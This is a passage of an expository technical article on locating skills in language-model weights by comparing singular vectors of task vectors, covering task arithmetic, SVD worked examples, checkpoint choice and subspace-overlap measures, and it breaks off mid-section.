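# Locating a skill in model weights by comparing the singular vectors of task vectors

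## Weight changes, singular vectors and what it means to locate a skill

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning continues training on narrower data, such as worked maths problems, which changes the weights slightly and gives the model a new or stronger skill. The change in the weights must somehow contain the skill, but it consists of billions of numbers, and hardly any of them mean anything on their own.

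One way to search through the weight change is to compare two fine-tuned models that started from the same weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks each model's change into directions ranked by strength. Some researchers look for the parts of the network where the two models' directions agree, and infer that those parts carry a skill both models have. Judging that inference requires knowing what a direction in a weight matrix is and what it would mean for a skill to be located in one part of the network.

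### The weight matrices of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

*OneComp* (2026), a paper on compressing models, lists seven large weight matrices per layer in the design that Meta's Llama models made common: four for attention and three for a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices together determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, the value matrix extracts the content that moves, and the output matrix adds the result to the residual stream. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) describes the query, key and value matrices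 as reading from the residual stream and the output matrix as writing back to it. Reading and writing are the field's usual metaphors for multiplication by these matrices. Attention is divided into parallel heads, each with its own slice of the four matrices.

The feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), treats each token by itself. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the computation, which for one token vector $x$ comes to

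$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big).$$

The gate and up matrices expand the vector to a greater width. SiLU is a smooth function that damps negative values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The down matrix then returns the result to the original width.

MLP matrices hold most of a layer's parameters, 66.8% in Llama-2-7B and 80.8% in the newer Llama-3-8B, according to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026). Llama-2-7B has 224 attention and MLP matrices across its 32 layers, and 96 of them are in MLPs. These shares are the baseline for judging a method that locates a skill mainly in MLP matrices.

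### Task vectors and task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the weight change a name. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights of a model minus the weights it started from:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Adding $\tau$ to the starting weights restores the fine-tuned model by definition, but other arithmetic on task vectors surprisingly works too. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted general text nearly as well. A random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. Adding the task vectors of two image-classification tasks to one model gave it, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of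 two separately fine-tuned models, and adding the vectors of all eight tasks gave it 91.2%.

Ilharco and colleagues also measured the cosine between pairs of task vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were close to perpendicular. The largest cosines were between tasks that obviously had something in common, such as two digit-recognition datasets and a traffic-sign dataset in which some signs bear numbers. The method discussed here grew out of that observation. Ilharco and colleagues knew which tasks were alike and found similar weight changes, whereas anyone locating a skill starts from similar changes and concludes that the tasks share a skill.

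Task arithmetic became a founding technique of model merging, which combines models by doing arithmetic on their weights, without further training. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis (Crisostomi, 2026), distinguishes two cases. Models trained on the same task from different random starts must be aligned before they can be averaged. Models fine-tuned on different tasks from the same pretrained weights already share a coordinate system, so their task vectors can be added directly. Ilharco and colleagues used a common starting point in every experiment, and element-wise arithmetic also requires the models to have the same architecture. The usual problem is interference, where the changes for one task disrupt those for another, and much of the merging literature consists of ways to trim, rescale or realign task vectors before adding them.

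The cosine between two whole task vectors is a single number for the entire network, so it can't be used to locate where two models agree. *Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps the weight changes in matrix form. The part of a task vector that belongs to one weight matrix in one layer is a task matrix, $\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_0$, and a Llama-2-7B fine-tune has 224 of them.

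### Taking a task matrix apart

Suppose a weight matrix takes in two numbers and puts out two, and fine-tuning changes it as follows (real fine-tuning moves weights far less):

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.3\\0.2&1.0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{ft}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.7&0.8\\0.6&2.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.1\\0.4&1.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

SVD rewrites the task matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

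$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top .$$

Each $v_i$ is a right singular vector, an input direction that the matrix responds to. Each $u_i$ is a left singular vector, the output direction that the matrix produces when the input has a component along $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which the matrix scales that component. All the vectors have length 1, the $v$'s are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $u$'s.

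To find them, multiply the matrix by its own transpose:

$$\Delta W^\top \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1.60&1.80\\1.80&2.65\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this product solve $\lambda^2-4.25\lambda+1=0$, which gives 4 and 0.25. The singular values are their square roots, $\sigma_1=2$ and $\sigma_2=0.5$. The matching eigenvectors are the right singular vectors, $v_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $v_2=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. Applying $\Delta W$ to each and dividing by its singular value gives the left ones, $u_1=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $u_2=(0.6,\,-0.8)$. Putting the pieces together:

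$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.96&1.28\\0.72&0.96\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.24&-0.18\\-0.32&0.24\end{pmatrix}.$$

The fine-tuned matrix does everything the old one did and adds two effects. When both input numbers are large and have the same sign (the direction $v_1$), it adds a strong push along $u_1$. When the first number is high and the second is low (the direction $v_2$), it adds a push along $u_2$ that is a quarter as strong. For the input $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the extra output is $2u_1=(1.6,\,1.2)$. The input $(1,\,0)$ contains 0.6 of $v_1$ and 0.8 of $v_2$, so the extra output is $0.6\times 2\,u_1+0.8\times 0.5\,u_2=(1.2,\,0.4)$, which matches the first column of $\Delta W$.

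The singular vectors are partly arbitrary. Reversing the signs of $v_1$ and $u_1$ together leaves their product unchanged, so software may return either version. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the corresponding directions among themselves is equally valid. Which vectors are called "left" and "right" depends on whether inputs are written as rows or columns. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses rows, so its left vectors are the inputs and its right vectors are the outputs.

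In the example, the leading piece accounts for 94% of the squared size of the matrix (4 out of 4.25). Real task matrices have thousands of pieces, and the leading ones similarly account for most of the effect. Gargiulo and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on 20 tasks, kept only the top 3% of pieces in each task matrix, and lost about 1.5% of mean accuracy. This is the best reason for comparing the leading singular vectors and ignoring the rest. However, the evidence comes from image classifiers, and a language model's fine-tuning could be less concentrated in the leading pieces.

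People can sometimes interpret these directions. Gentile and colleagues decomposed attention heads in CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, and matched the output directions to phrases. One direction matched shades of red, and another matched winter scenes. These were singular vectors of the weights themselves, not of a change in them. A large singular value doesn't mean that a task uses the direction, because a matrix can respond strongly to an input that rarely occurs in the task, or write something that the task doesn't need. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes a direction that had the largest singular value in its attention head and a clear link to feminine words, but the method gave it a weight of almost zero for the task under study.

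### Three things "located" can mean

Researchers who say that a skill is located in some part of a network may be making any of three claims.

Necessity means that the skill needs these weights, which can be tested by removing them. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) set the output of selected attention heads to zero in Llama and Qwen models. Zeroing as few as five heads lowered scores on the target skill, such as mathematics or code, by up to 60%, while scores on unrelated tasks mostly stayed about the same.

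Sufficiency is the claim that these weights are enough to transfer the skill. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested it by grafting: they copied a small set of fine-tuned values into the pretrained model and left every other weight unchanged. In RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, grafts of at most 0.01% of the parameters (fewer than 8,500 numbers) recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned performance. They found those parameters by optimising for task performance. Equally small grafts of the parameters that had moved furthest worked much worse, which is a reason for caution about any method that judges a weight's importance by how much it changed. The result also depended on the training algorithm. After fine-tuning with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, they found no small graft that performed well unless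 they had penalised weight movement during training.

When Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the models did poorly. They call the heads necessary but not sufficient. "Enough" meant something different in the grafting experiment, because a graft has a whole working model around it, while the isolated heads had very little. The grafting sense is the relevant one for moving a skill from one model to another.

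Specificity is the claim that the weights serve this skill and not others. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested all three properties on single facts, such as the official language of a country. For each fact and question format, they trained a mask to select a small set of heads and neurons. In one representative case, removing a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89% and changed accuracy elsewhere by at most 8%. Restoring the set's activity in a run with the country's name blanked out recovered at least 69% of the lost accuracy. The model used different parameters for an open question and a multiple-choice question about the same fact. We can't assume that skills behave like facts in this respect, but if they do, algebra in plain text and algebra in a photographed worksheet might not share a location either.

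All of this assumes that the location is small. Otherwise the whole model would qualify, since, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes, a full model is technically both necessary and sufficient for everything it does. A component can also take part in a task without helping. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for sets of up to three attention heads whose removal improves a model. Removing one such set raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, from 70.4% to 83.5%.

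### The proposal, and its appeal

In *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared a language model fine-tuned for mathematics with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, built on the same base model. They take a layer to carry mathematical reasoning if the two models' task matrices point the same way there, judged by the cosine between their leading singular vectors. They merge the maths model's changes into the vision-language model only at those layers.

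The cosine alone tests none of the three claims, since computing it involves no removal, no transfer and no second skill. Merging the chosen layers and measuring the result is a kind of graft, so a gain in maths is evidence about sufficiency but little evidence about necessity. The gain may not even show where the receiving model's own mathematical ability is located, because a change can work well in layers where the ability wasn't already present. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that a standard technique for tracing where a model recalls a fact failed to identify the MLP layers where editing the fact worked best.

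The score is appealing because it takes little computation and doesn't require running a model or collecting maths problems. Testing heads one at a time can take thousands of evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues cut that number by a factor of up to 50, but each remaining evaluation still needs maths problems and a working copy of the model. Elhelo and colleagues had to train a separate mask for each fact and format. Methods that record a network's internal activity also inherit the biases of the data the experimenter feeds in, which is the main reason Gentile and colleagues give for working from weights alone. Comparing singular vectors requires only the weights of the two fine-tuned models and their common starting point, and one decomposition per task matrix.

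## Choosing the models and taking the difference

The procedure starts with three sets of weights: a donor that has the skill, a receiver that should gain it, and an earlier checkpoint (weights saved during training) to subtract from both. The choice of checkpoint matters as much as the choice of models because it determines which training the singular vectors describe.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

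The cosine between two singular vectors multiplies their entries position by position, which only makes sense if each position means the same thing in both models. A shared architecture guarantees that the vectors have the same number of entries, but not that those entries correspond.

An MLP has thousands of hidden units between its up and down matrices, and their order is arbitrary. Shuffling the rows of the gate and up matrices, and the columns of the down matrix to match, leaves the model's function unchanged. But an input direction of the down matrix that was $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ might now be $(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$, and the cosine between the two is 0.48 instead of 1. Two models trained from different random starts are unlikely to end up with the same order, and the coordinates of their residual streams won't match either. But two models fine-tuned from the same weights mostly keep the order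 of those weights.

Subtracting the wrong ancestor causes no software error, because subtraction works on any two matrices of the same shape and SVD works on the result. The researcher therefore has to use documentation to confirm which model is the ancestor. Hu and colleagues limit their method to models of the same size built on the same foundation model.

Models with a common ancestor may still have drifted far apart. *DRIFT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance between reasoning models and vision-language models layer by layer. The Llama and Mistral variants had stayed fairly close to each other, while the Qwen variants were much more dispersed. The further the weights move, the less safe it is to assume that a weight at a given position still plays the same role as in the ancestor.

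### A task vector contains every stage since the starting point

It is tempting to call the difference between a maths model and its ancestor "the maths vector". In fact it contains everything that training changed after the chosen checkpoint. Hu and colleagues list the ancestry of their models, and the three pairs in their main experiments look like this:

| Model | Role | Direct parent | Source model |
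|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | receiver | Vicuna-v1.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
| ToRA-Code-7B | donor | Code Llama-7B | Llama-2-7B |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | receiver | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | donor | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
| InternVL3-8B-Instruct | receiver | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | donor | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |

Only the Qwen2 pair has no intermediate model on either side. Vicuna is Llama-2 fine-tuned on conversations, and LLaVA adds training on images. Code Llama is Llama-2 with a long further stage of training on code, and ToRA-Code adds maths problems solved with a mixture of written reasoning and short programs. For any weight matrix, the difference from Llama-2 is therefore a sum of stages:

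$$W_{\text{ToRA-Code}}-W_{\text{Llama-2}}=\underbrace{(W_{\text{Code Llama}}-W_{\text{Llama-2}})}_{\text{code}}+\underbrace{(W_{\text{ToRA-Code}}-W_{\text{Code Llama}})}_{\text{maths}}$$

$$W_{\text{LLaVA}}-W_{\text{Llama-2}}=\underbrace{(W_{\text{Vicuna}}-W_{\text{Llama-2}})}_{\text{chat}}+\underbrace{(W_{\text{LLaVA}}-W_{\text{Vicuna}})}_{\text{images}}$$

The sums are exact because the intermediate weights cancel. Agreement between the two task matrices could come from any of four pairings: code with chat, code with images, maths with chat, or maths with images. The first two don't involve the maths stage.

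The subtraction also removes whatever the ancestor could already do. If LLaVA gets most of its arithmetic ability from Llama-2, that ability is in neither task vector. Training on images may not teach the model any maths, and can even weaken the maths it has, so the receiver's task vector may contain little of the skill the comparison is supposed to find.

Published descriptions of a model's ancestry can leave out training stages, too. Hu and colleagues give Vicuna as the base of Table-LLaVA, a model for reading tables, but elsewhere they describe it as LLaVA with further fine-tuning. Subtracting Vicuna from both LLaVA and Table-LLaVA would therefore give task vectors that agree simply because both include the same image training.

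### How a large stage hides a small one

Singular vectors, unlike the weights, don't add up stage by stage. Suppose that a long stage of training $S$ turns an ancestor A into a model B. Two teams then fine-tune B, one on maths (change $M$) and one on images (change $V$):

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

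The maths change responds to the input direction $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and the image change to $(0.71,\,-0.71)$. These are perpendicular, so subtracting B from both models gives a cosine of 0. Subtracting A instead gives

$$S+M=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S+V=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading right singular vectors are now $(1.000,\,0.016)$ and $(1.000,\,-0.016)$, with a cosine of 0.9995. The two models seem to agree almost perfectly, and all of the agreement comes from $S$.

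The second right singular vector of $S+M$ isn't close to the maths direction, $(0.71,\,0.71)$, either. It has to be perpendicular to the first, which makes it $(-0.016,\,1.000)$. A real matrix has thousands of dimensions, so the direction of a small stage could more easily show up among the later singular vectors. But Hu and colleagues select layers using only the first pair.

A large stage on only one side has the opposite effect and can make identical changes look different. Suppose two models learn the same maths change $M$, one starting from A and the other from B. Subtracting A from both gives leading input directions of $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and $(1.000,\,0.016)$, with a cosine of 0.72. In thousands of dimensions the cosine could fall nearly to 0.

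LLaVA and ToRA-Code are closer to this one-sided case, since they share no stage after Llama-2. The code stage probably dominates ToRA-Code's task matrices because it involved much more text. If so, the score mostly compares code training with whatever dominates LLaVA's matrices. A high score would still need an explanation, but the obvious one wouldn't be that both models learned maths there.

The same issue affects how to interpret low agreement. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones relative to a "shared base". They found similarities below 0.1 between the leading subspaces throughout the network, and inferred that reasoning and instruction following interfere little with each other. They mainly compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and acknowledged in a footnote that the first descends from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.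 If the shared base is Qwen2.5-7B, the reasoning model's task matrices also include the weight changes from an extra stage of maths training, which could account for some of the low similarity.

The switch to long written reasoning may be a large change by itself. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports a much greater distance between a model that reasons at length and one that answers directly than between models specialised in different subjects. The leading directions of a DeepSeek-R1 distillation might therefore reflect its style of answering more than its mathematical skill.

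### Which checkpoint Hu and colleagues subtract

The algorithm in Hu and colleagues subtracts a single pretrained model $W_0$ from both the donor and the receiver. They name Llama-2 as the foundation of the LLaVA, ToRA and MetaMath models, and Qwen2 as the foundation of the Qwen series. LLaVA and ToRA-Code were trained directly from different models, so a single $W_0$ for that pair is almost certainly Llama-2-7B. The paper doesn't state this explicitly, and there appears to be no public code to check.

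Hu and colleagues define the maths task vector as the result of fine-tuning $W_0$ on maths data. On this reading, that definition fits MetaMath-7B and ToRA-7B, which are both direct descendants of Llama-2, but not ToRA-Code. They also plotted the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of task matrices in 30 MLP layers and found a large gap between LLaVA and two maths models, one of them ToRA-Code. They attribute the gap to the difference between learning from images with text and learning from written maths problems. For ToRA-Code, the code stage could also explain the gap.

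A quick check is to score LLaVA's layers once against ToRA-Code-7B and once against ToRA-7B, which never went through Code Llama. If the same layers rank highest both times, the code stage probably isn't responsible for the selection.

### Subtracting a nearer checkpoint

The more direct remedy is to subtract the last checkpoint before the skill was trained. For the LLaVA pair, the differences would be ToRA-Code minus Code Llama and LLaVA minus Vicuna. Code Llama and Vicuna are different starting points, but both descend from Llama-2, so the positions should still correspond.

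Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, used a nearer checkpoint to move reasoning ability between models, though they added whole vectors and didn't compare singular vectors. They took two public Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One had learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. The other had gone through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. The reasoning vector is the difference:

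$$v_{\text{reason}}=\theta_{\text{GRPO}}-\theta_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The idea is that both models learned the content of GSM8K, so the subtraction removes it and leaves what reinforcement learning added. Zbeeb and colleagues then added the vector at full strength to the official Qwen2.5-Instruct model of the same size. They tested the result with and without the prompt "Think step by step", on GSM8K, on HumanEval (writing Python functions) and on BigBenchHard (logic and multi-step puzzles). Accuracy in percent:

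| Benchmark | Size | Instruct model | With vector | With vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 1.5B | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| HumanEval | 7B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| BigBenchHard | 1.5B | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| BigBenchHard | 7B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

Every score improved, including those on code, which is notable because the vector came from maths training. But the gains are smaller than the headline figures suggest. The figures in the abstract compare the last column with the unmodified model without the prompt. There is no result for the unmodified model with the prompt, so the prompt may account for some of the improvement. The vector alone added 2.2 points on HumanEval at 1.5B, which is fewer than four of the benchmark's 164 problems, and every figure comes from a single run. The large BigBenchHard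 gain starts from 6.7%, a score so low that part of the gain may come from the vector making the model put its answers in the expected format.

Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted the vector from the 1.5B model, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 33.4% even with the prompt. This is some evidence that the vector matters for reasoning, but any sufficiently large change to a model can damage it, and they don't report the control that Ilharco and colleagues used for task vectors, a random vector of the same size.

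What the difference contains also depends on where GRPO started, which the paper leaves unclear. In one place the GRPO model is a checkpoint "further trained on the same data", which suggests that it continued from the SFT model. Elsewhere the two are counterparts with the same initialisation. If GRPO continued from SFT, the vector is the reinforcement-learning stage alone. If both started from the same base, then

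$$v_{\text{reason}}=(\theta_{\text{GRPO}}-\theta_{\text{base}})-(\theta_{\text{SFT}}-\theta_{\text{base}}),$$

and adding the vector also undoes whatever SFT did, good or bad. Even in the cleaner case, reinforcement learning changes answer format, length and style along with reasoning, besides the accidents of a particular run. A nearer checkpoint removes earlier stages, but it can't separate things that the model learned in the same stage.

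*DRIFT* subtracts the vision-language model directly from the reasoning model, so it doesn't need to choose an ancestor. The ancestor cancels, and the result equals the reasoning task vector minus the visual one. *DRIFT* uses this difference to nudge further training towards the reasoning model. The difference is unsuitable for finding where the two task vectors agree, because that requires comparing them separately.

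### Matrices, LoRA and precision

Comparisons usually include the attention and MLP matrices of the language model. Hu and colleagues leave out the image encoder and the layers that connect it to the language model, because a text-only donor has no matching layers. Normalisation layers hold vectors, which SVD can't split into several directions. Embedding matrices have one row per token, so their rows no longer match between models if a fine-tune adds to or changes the vocabulary.

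Fine-tuning with LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank addition to them. *Label Free Cross Task LoRA Merging with Null Space Compression* (2026) writes this change as $\Delta W=BA$, where $A$ projects the input down to a few dimensions. The researcher should multiply the two factors before comparing models, because many different pairs of $B$ and $A$ give the same product. A rank-16 LoRA has at most 16 nonzero singular values, and any further singular vectors that software returns are arbitrary. When one model has LoRA changes and the other has full ones, a difference in agreement may come from the training method. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) describes fully fine-tuning one of two models so that both differences would cover full weight matrices.

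The SVD takes little compute by the standards of language models. An MLP matrix in Llama-2-7B measures 4,096 by 11,008, and decomposing all 224 task matrices takes very roughly as much arithmetic as running the model on some tens of thousands of tokens. A truncated method that computes only the leading directions needs less. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *FRISM*, decomposed a reasoning model's task matrices and kept only the top 256 directions in each. Merging the truncated matrices into a vision-language model preserved most of the benefit of merging the full ones, which is some evidence that the leading directions account for much of the useful change in language models as well as in image classifiers.

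Low precision can erase small weight changes. Developers usually release weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits. The nearest values that bf16 can store on either side of a weight $w$ are between $|w|/256$ and $|w|/128$ away (*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, 2026). For a weight of 0.02, the spacing is about 0.00012, so a change of 0.00005 may disappear when the developer saves the model. Converting both checkpoints to 32 bits before subtracting avoids further rounding but can't recover changes already lost.

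Rounding losses can be large. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) found that 26% to 79% of the entries in the weight difference were exactly zero after reinforcement learning and preference training of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The leading singular vectors combine many entries, so rounding may affect them less than it affects individual weights. Still, it is a drawback of subtracting the nearer checkpoint. Subtracting Code Llama from ToRA-Code isolates the maths stage, whereas subtracting Llama-2 mixes code with maths, but the Code Llama difference is smaller and rounding may have erased a larger share of it.

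## Measuring how far two sets of singular vectors agree

For every weight matrix, subtraction and SVD produce two ranked lists of directions, one from the donor and one from the receiver. In Llama-2-7B, each list can hold up to 4,096 directions, so a matrix can have almost 17 million pairs to compare. To choose layers, researchers must reduce these comparisons to one number per matrix. They do this in several ways, and two common methods can disagree completely, with one giving 0 and the other 1 for the same pair of matrices.

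### Comparing directions of the same rank

Hu and colleagues compare each right singular vector of one task matrix with the vector of the same rank in the other. Their corresponding-angle score for rank $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{\langle v_i^A,\,v_i^B\rangle}{\|v_i^A\|\,\|v_i^B\|},$$

where $A$ is the maths model's task matrix and $B$ is the vision-language model's. Since singular vectors have length 1, the score is a plain dot product. Only $S_1$ counts when they choose layers.

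They take the term from Chen, Wang and colleagues' 2019 paper on domain adaptation, *Transferability vs. Discriminability*. Domain adaptation means training a classifier on labelled images of one kind, such as computer renderings, so that it also works on unlabelled images of another kind, such as photographs. Chen and colleagues collected a network's internal features in a matrix for each kind of image, then measured the angle between singular vectors with the same index. They concluded that the vectors with the largest singular values dominate what transfers between the two kinds of image. Those vectors were directions in a network's activity on data, so the finding doesn't necessarily apply to directions in a weight change.

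The same group, Chen, Wang and colleagues, soon applied the score to weights in *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer* (2019), comparing an image classifier before and after fine-tuning on indoor scenes. They favored pairing vectors by rank because the older alternative, principal angles, pairs whichever directions lie closest. That can match a very strong direction in one matrix with a very weak one in the other, although the two play different roles. The concern is reasonable, but pairing by exact rank is a fragile way to address it.

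Suppose two task matrices each have 4,096 inputs and respond to only two of them. Matrix $A$ responds to the first input, $e_1$, with strength 5 and to the second, $e_2$, with strength 4. Matrix $B$ responds to $e_2$ with strength 5 and to $e_1$ with strength 4. If each input feeds the output with the same number, the parts of the matrices that aren't zero are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

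The right singular vectors of $A$, in order, are $e_1$ and $e_2$. Those of $B$ are $e_2$ and $e_1$. Both scores are therefore zero:

$$S_1=\langle e_1,e_2\rangle=0,\qquad S_2=\langle e_2,e_1\rangle=0.$$

A layer with these two task matrices would fail any positive threshold, even though the matrices are nearly the same. If we flatten each matrix into a vector and compare the two, as Ilharco and colleagues did with whole task vectors, their cosine is $(5\times4+4\times5)/(5^2+4^2)=40/41$, or about 0.98.

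Singular vectors also have arbitrary signs, so two identical directions can score −1. Hu and colleagues' formula keeps the sign, but their plots show absolute values. A selection rule needs the absolute value, since otherwise it can reject a perfect match. A later step of their method weights each direction in proportion to $\exp(S_i)$, so the sign matters there too. Without the absolute value, a direction with a cosine of 0.9 gets a weight of either 2.46 or 0.41 before normalisation, depending only on which sign the software returned.

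Taking the absolute value discards whether two models respond to the same input direction in the same way or in opposite ways, with one adding a component along $u$ and the other subtracting it. The product $\langle u_i^A,u_i^B\rangle\langle v_i^A,v_i^B\rangle$ keeps that information. It is negative when the two effects are opposed, and flipping the signs of a matching $u$ and $v$ together doesn't change it.

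### Principal angles and subspace overlap

Comparing the subspaces that the leading directions span avoids the ordering problem. A subspace contains every linear combination of the directions that span it, so the order in which SVD lists them makes no difference.

Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, define the principal angles one at a time. For subspaces $F$ and $G$, the smallest angle satisfies

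$$\cos\theta_1=\max_{u\in F,\;v\in G}u^\top v,\qquad \|u\|=\|v\|=1.$$

The first angle is the smallest angle between any direction in $F$ and any direction in $G$. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used, until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

No actual search is necessary. Put the leading $k$ right singular vectors of $A$ into the columns of a matrix $Q_A$, do the same for $B$, and compute

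$$M=Q_A^\top Q_B.$$

The singular values of $M$ are the cosines of the principal angles. Any unit vector in $F$ has the form $Q_A y$ and any unit vector in $G$ has the form $Q_B z$, where $y$ and $z$ have length 1. The dot product of $Q_A y$ and $Q_B z$ is $y^\top M z$, and its maximum is the largest singular value of $M$. The remaining angles follow in the same way. All the cosines lie between 0 and 1, which removes the sign problem. Björck and Golub note that the angles are unique even when more than one pair of directions achieves them.

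For the swapped matrices with $k=2$,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}\langle e_1,e_2\rangle&\langle e_1,e_1\rangle\\\langle e_2,e_2\rangle&\langle e_2,e_1\rangle\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both singular values are 1, so both principal angles are 0 degrees. The corresponding-angle scores are the diagonal entries of $M$, and here both are 0 because all the agreement is in the off-diagonal entries.

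Subspace overlap turns the angles into one number by averaging their squared cosines:

$$O_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i=\frac{\|Q_A^\top Q_B\|_F^2}{k}.$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so computing the overlap doesn't require the SVD of $M$. In the example, the overlap is $(0+1+1+0)/2=1$.

In a less extreme case, let $F$ contain $e_1$ and $e_2$, and let $G$ contain $e_1$ and a direction that leans 60 degrees from $e_2$ towards $e_3$. The principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees, the squared cosines are 1 and 0.25, and their average, the overlap, is 0.625. Quite different situations can have the same average. With ten vectors, an overlap of 0.5 could mean five shared directions and five unrelated ones, or ten principal angles of 45 degrees. The individual angles are therefore more useful for finding a specific shared direction.

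Some papers get the same quantities from projections. The matrix $P_A=Q_AQ_A^\top$ removes from a vector everything outside the subspace of $A$, and $P_B$ does the same for $B$. Applying both leaves a shared direction untouched and shrinks a partly shared one. The nonzero eigenvalues of a product don't change when its factors rotate cyclically, so

$$P_AP_B=Q_AQ_A^\top Q_BQ_B^\top\quad\text{and}\quad Q_B^\top Q_AQ_A^\top Q_B=M^\top M$$

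have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of $M^\top M$ are the squares of the singular values of $M$, which are the squared cosines of the principal angles. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, use this to split task vectors into shared and unique parts. They count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees. In the example with angles of 0 and 60 degrees, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.25, so only one direction would qualify.

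Other papers report distances. Wu and Pan (2026), in *GRAM*, sort models into groups before merging them, using the squared chordal distance

$$d_c^2=k-\|Q_A^\top Q_B\|_F^2=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sin^2\theta_i.$$

This is $k(1-O_k)$, so it carries the same information as the overlap.

### How many directions to keep

Subspace overlap depends heavily on how many directions are kept. At $k=1$ it is the square of $S_1$ and has the same weakness. If all directions are kept and both matrices are square with no zero singular values, each set of singular vectors spans the whole space, so the overlap is always 1. The objection from Chen and colleagues does apply here, because strength determines which directions are kept, but principal angles ignore differences in strength among them.

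*Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps ten singular vectors from every matrix. This makes layers easy to compare, but ten vectors may account for nearly all of a concentrated weight change and very little of a diffuse one.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, fix the share of energy instead, where energy means the sum of the squared singular values. For a chosen share $\eta$, they keep the smallest number of leading vectors that reaches it, which gives $k_A$ vectors for one matrix and $k_B$ for the other. Their Mode Subspace Overlap is

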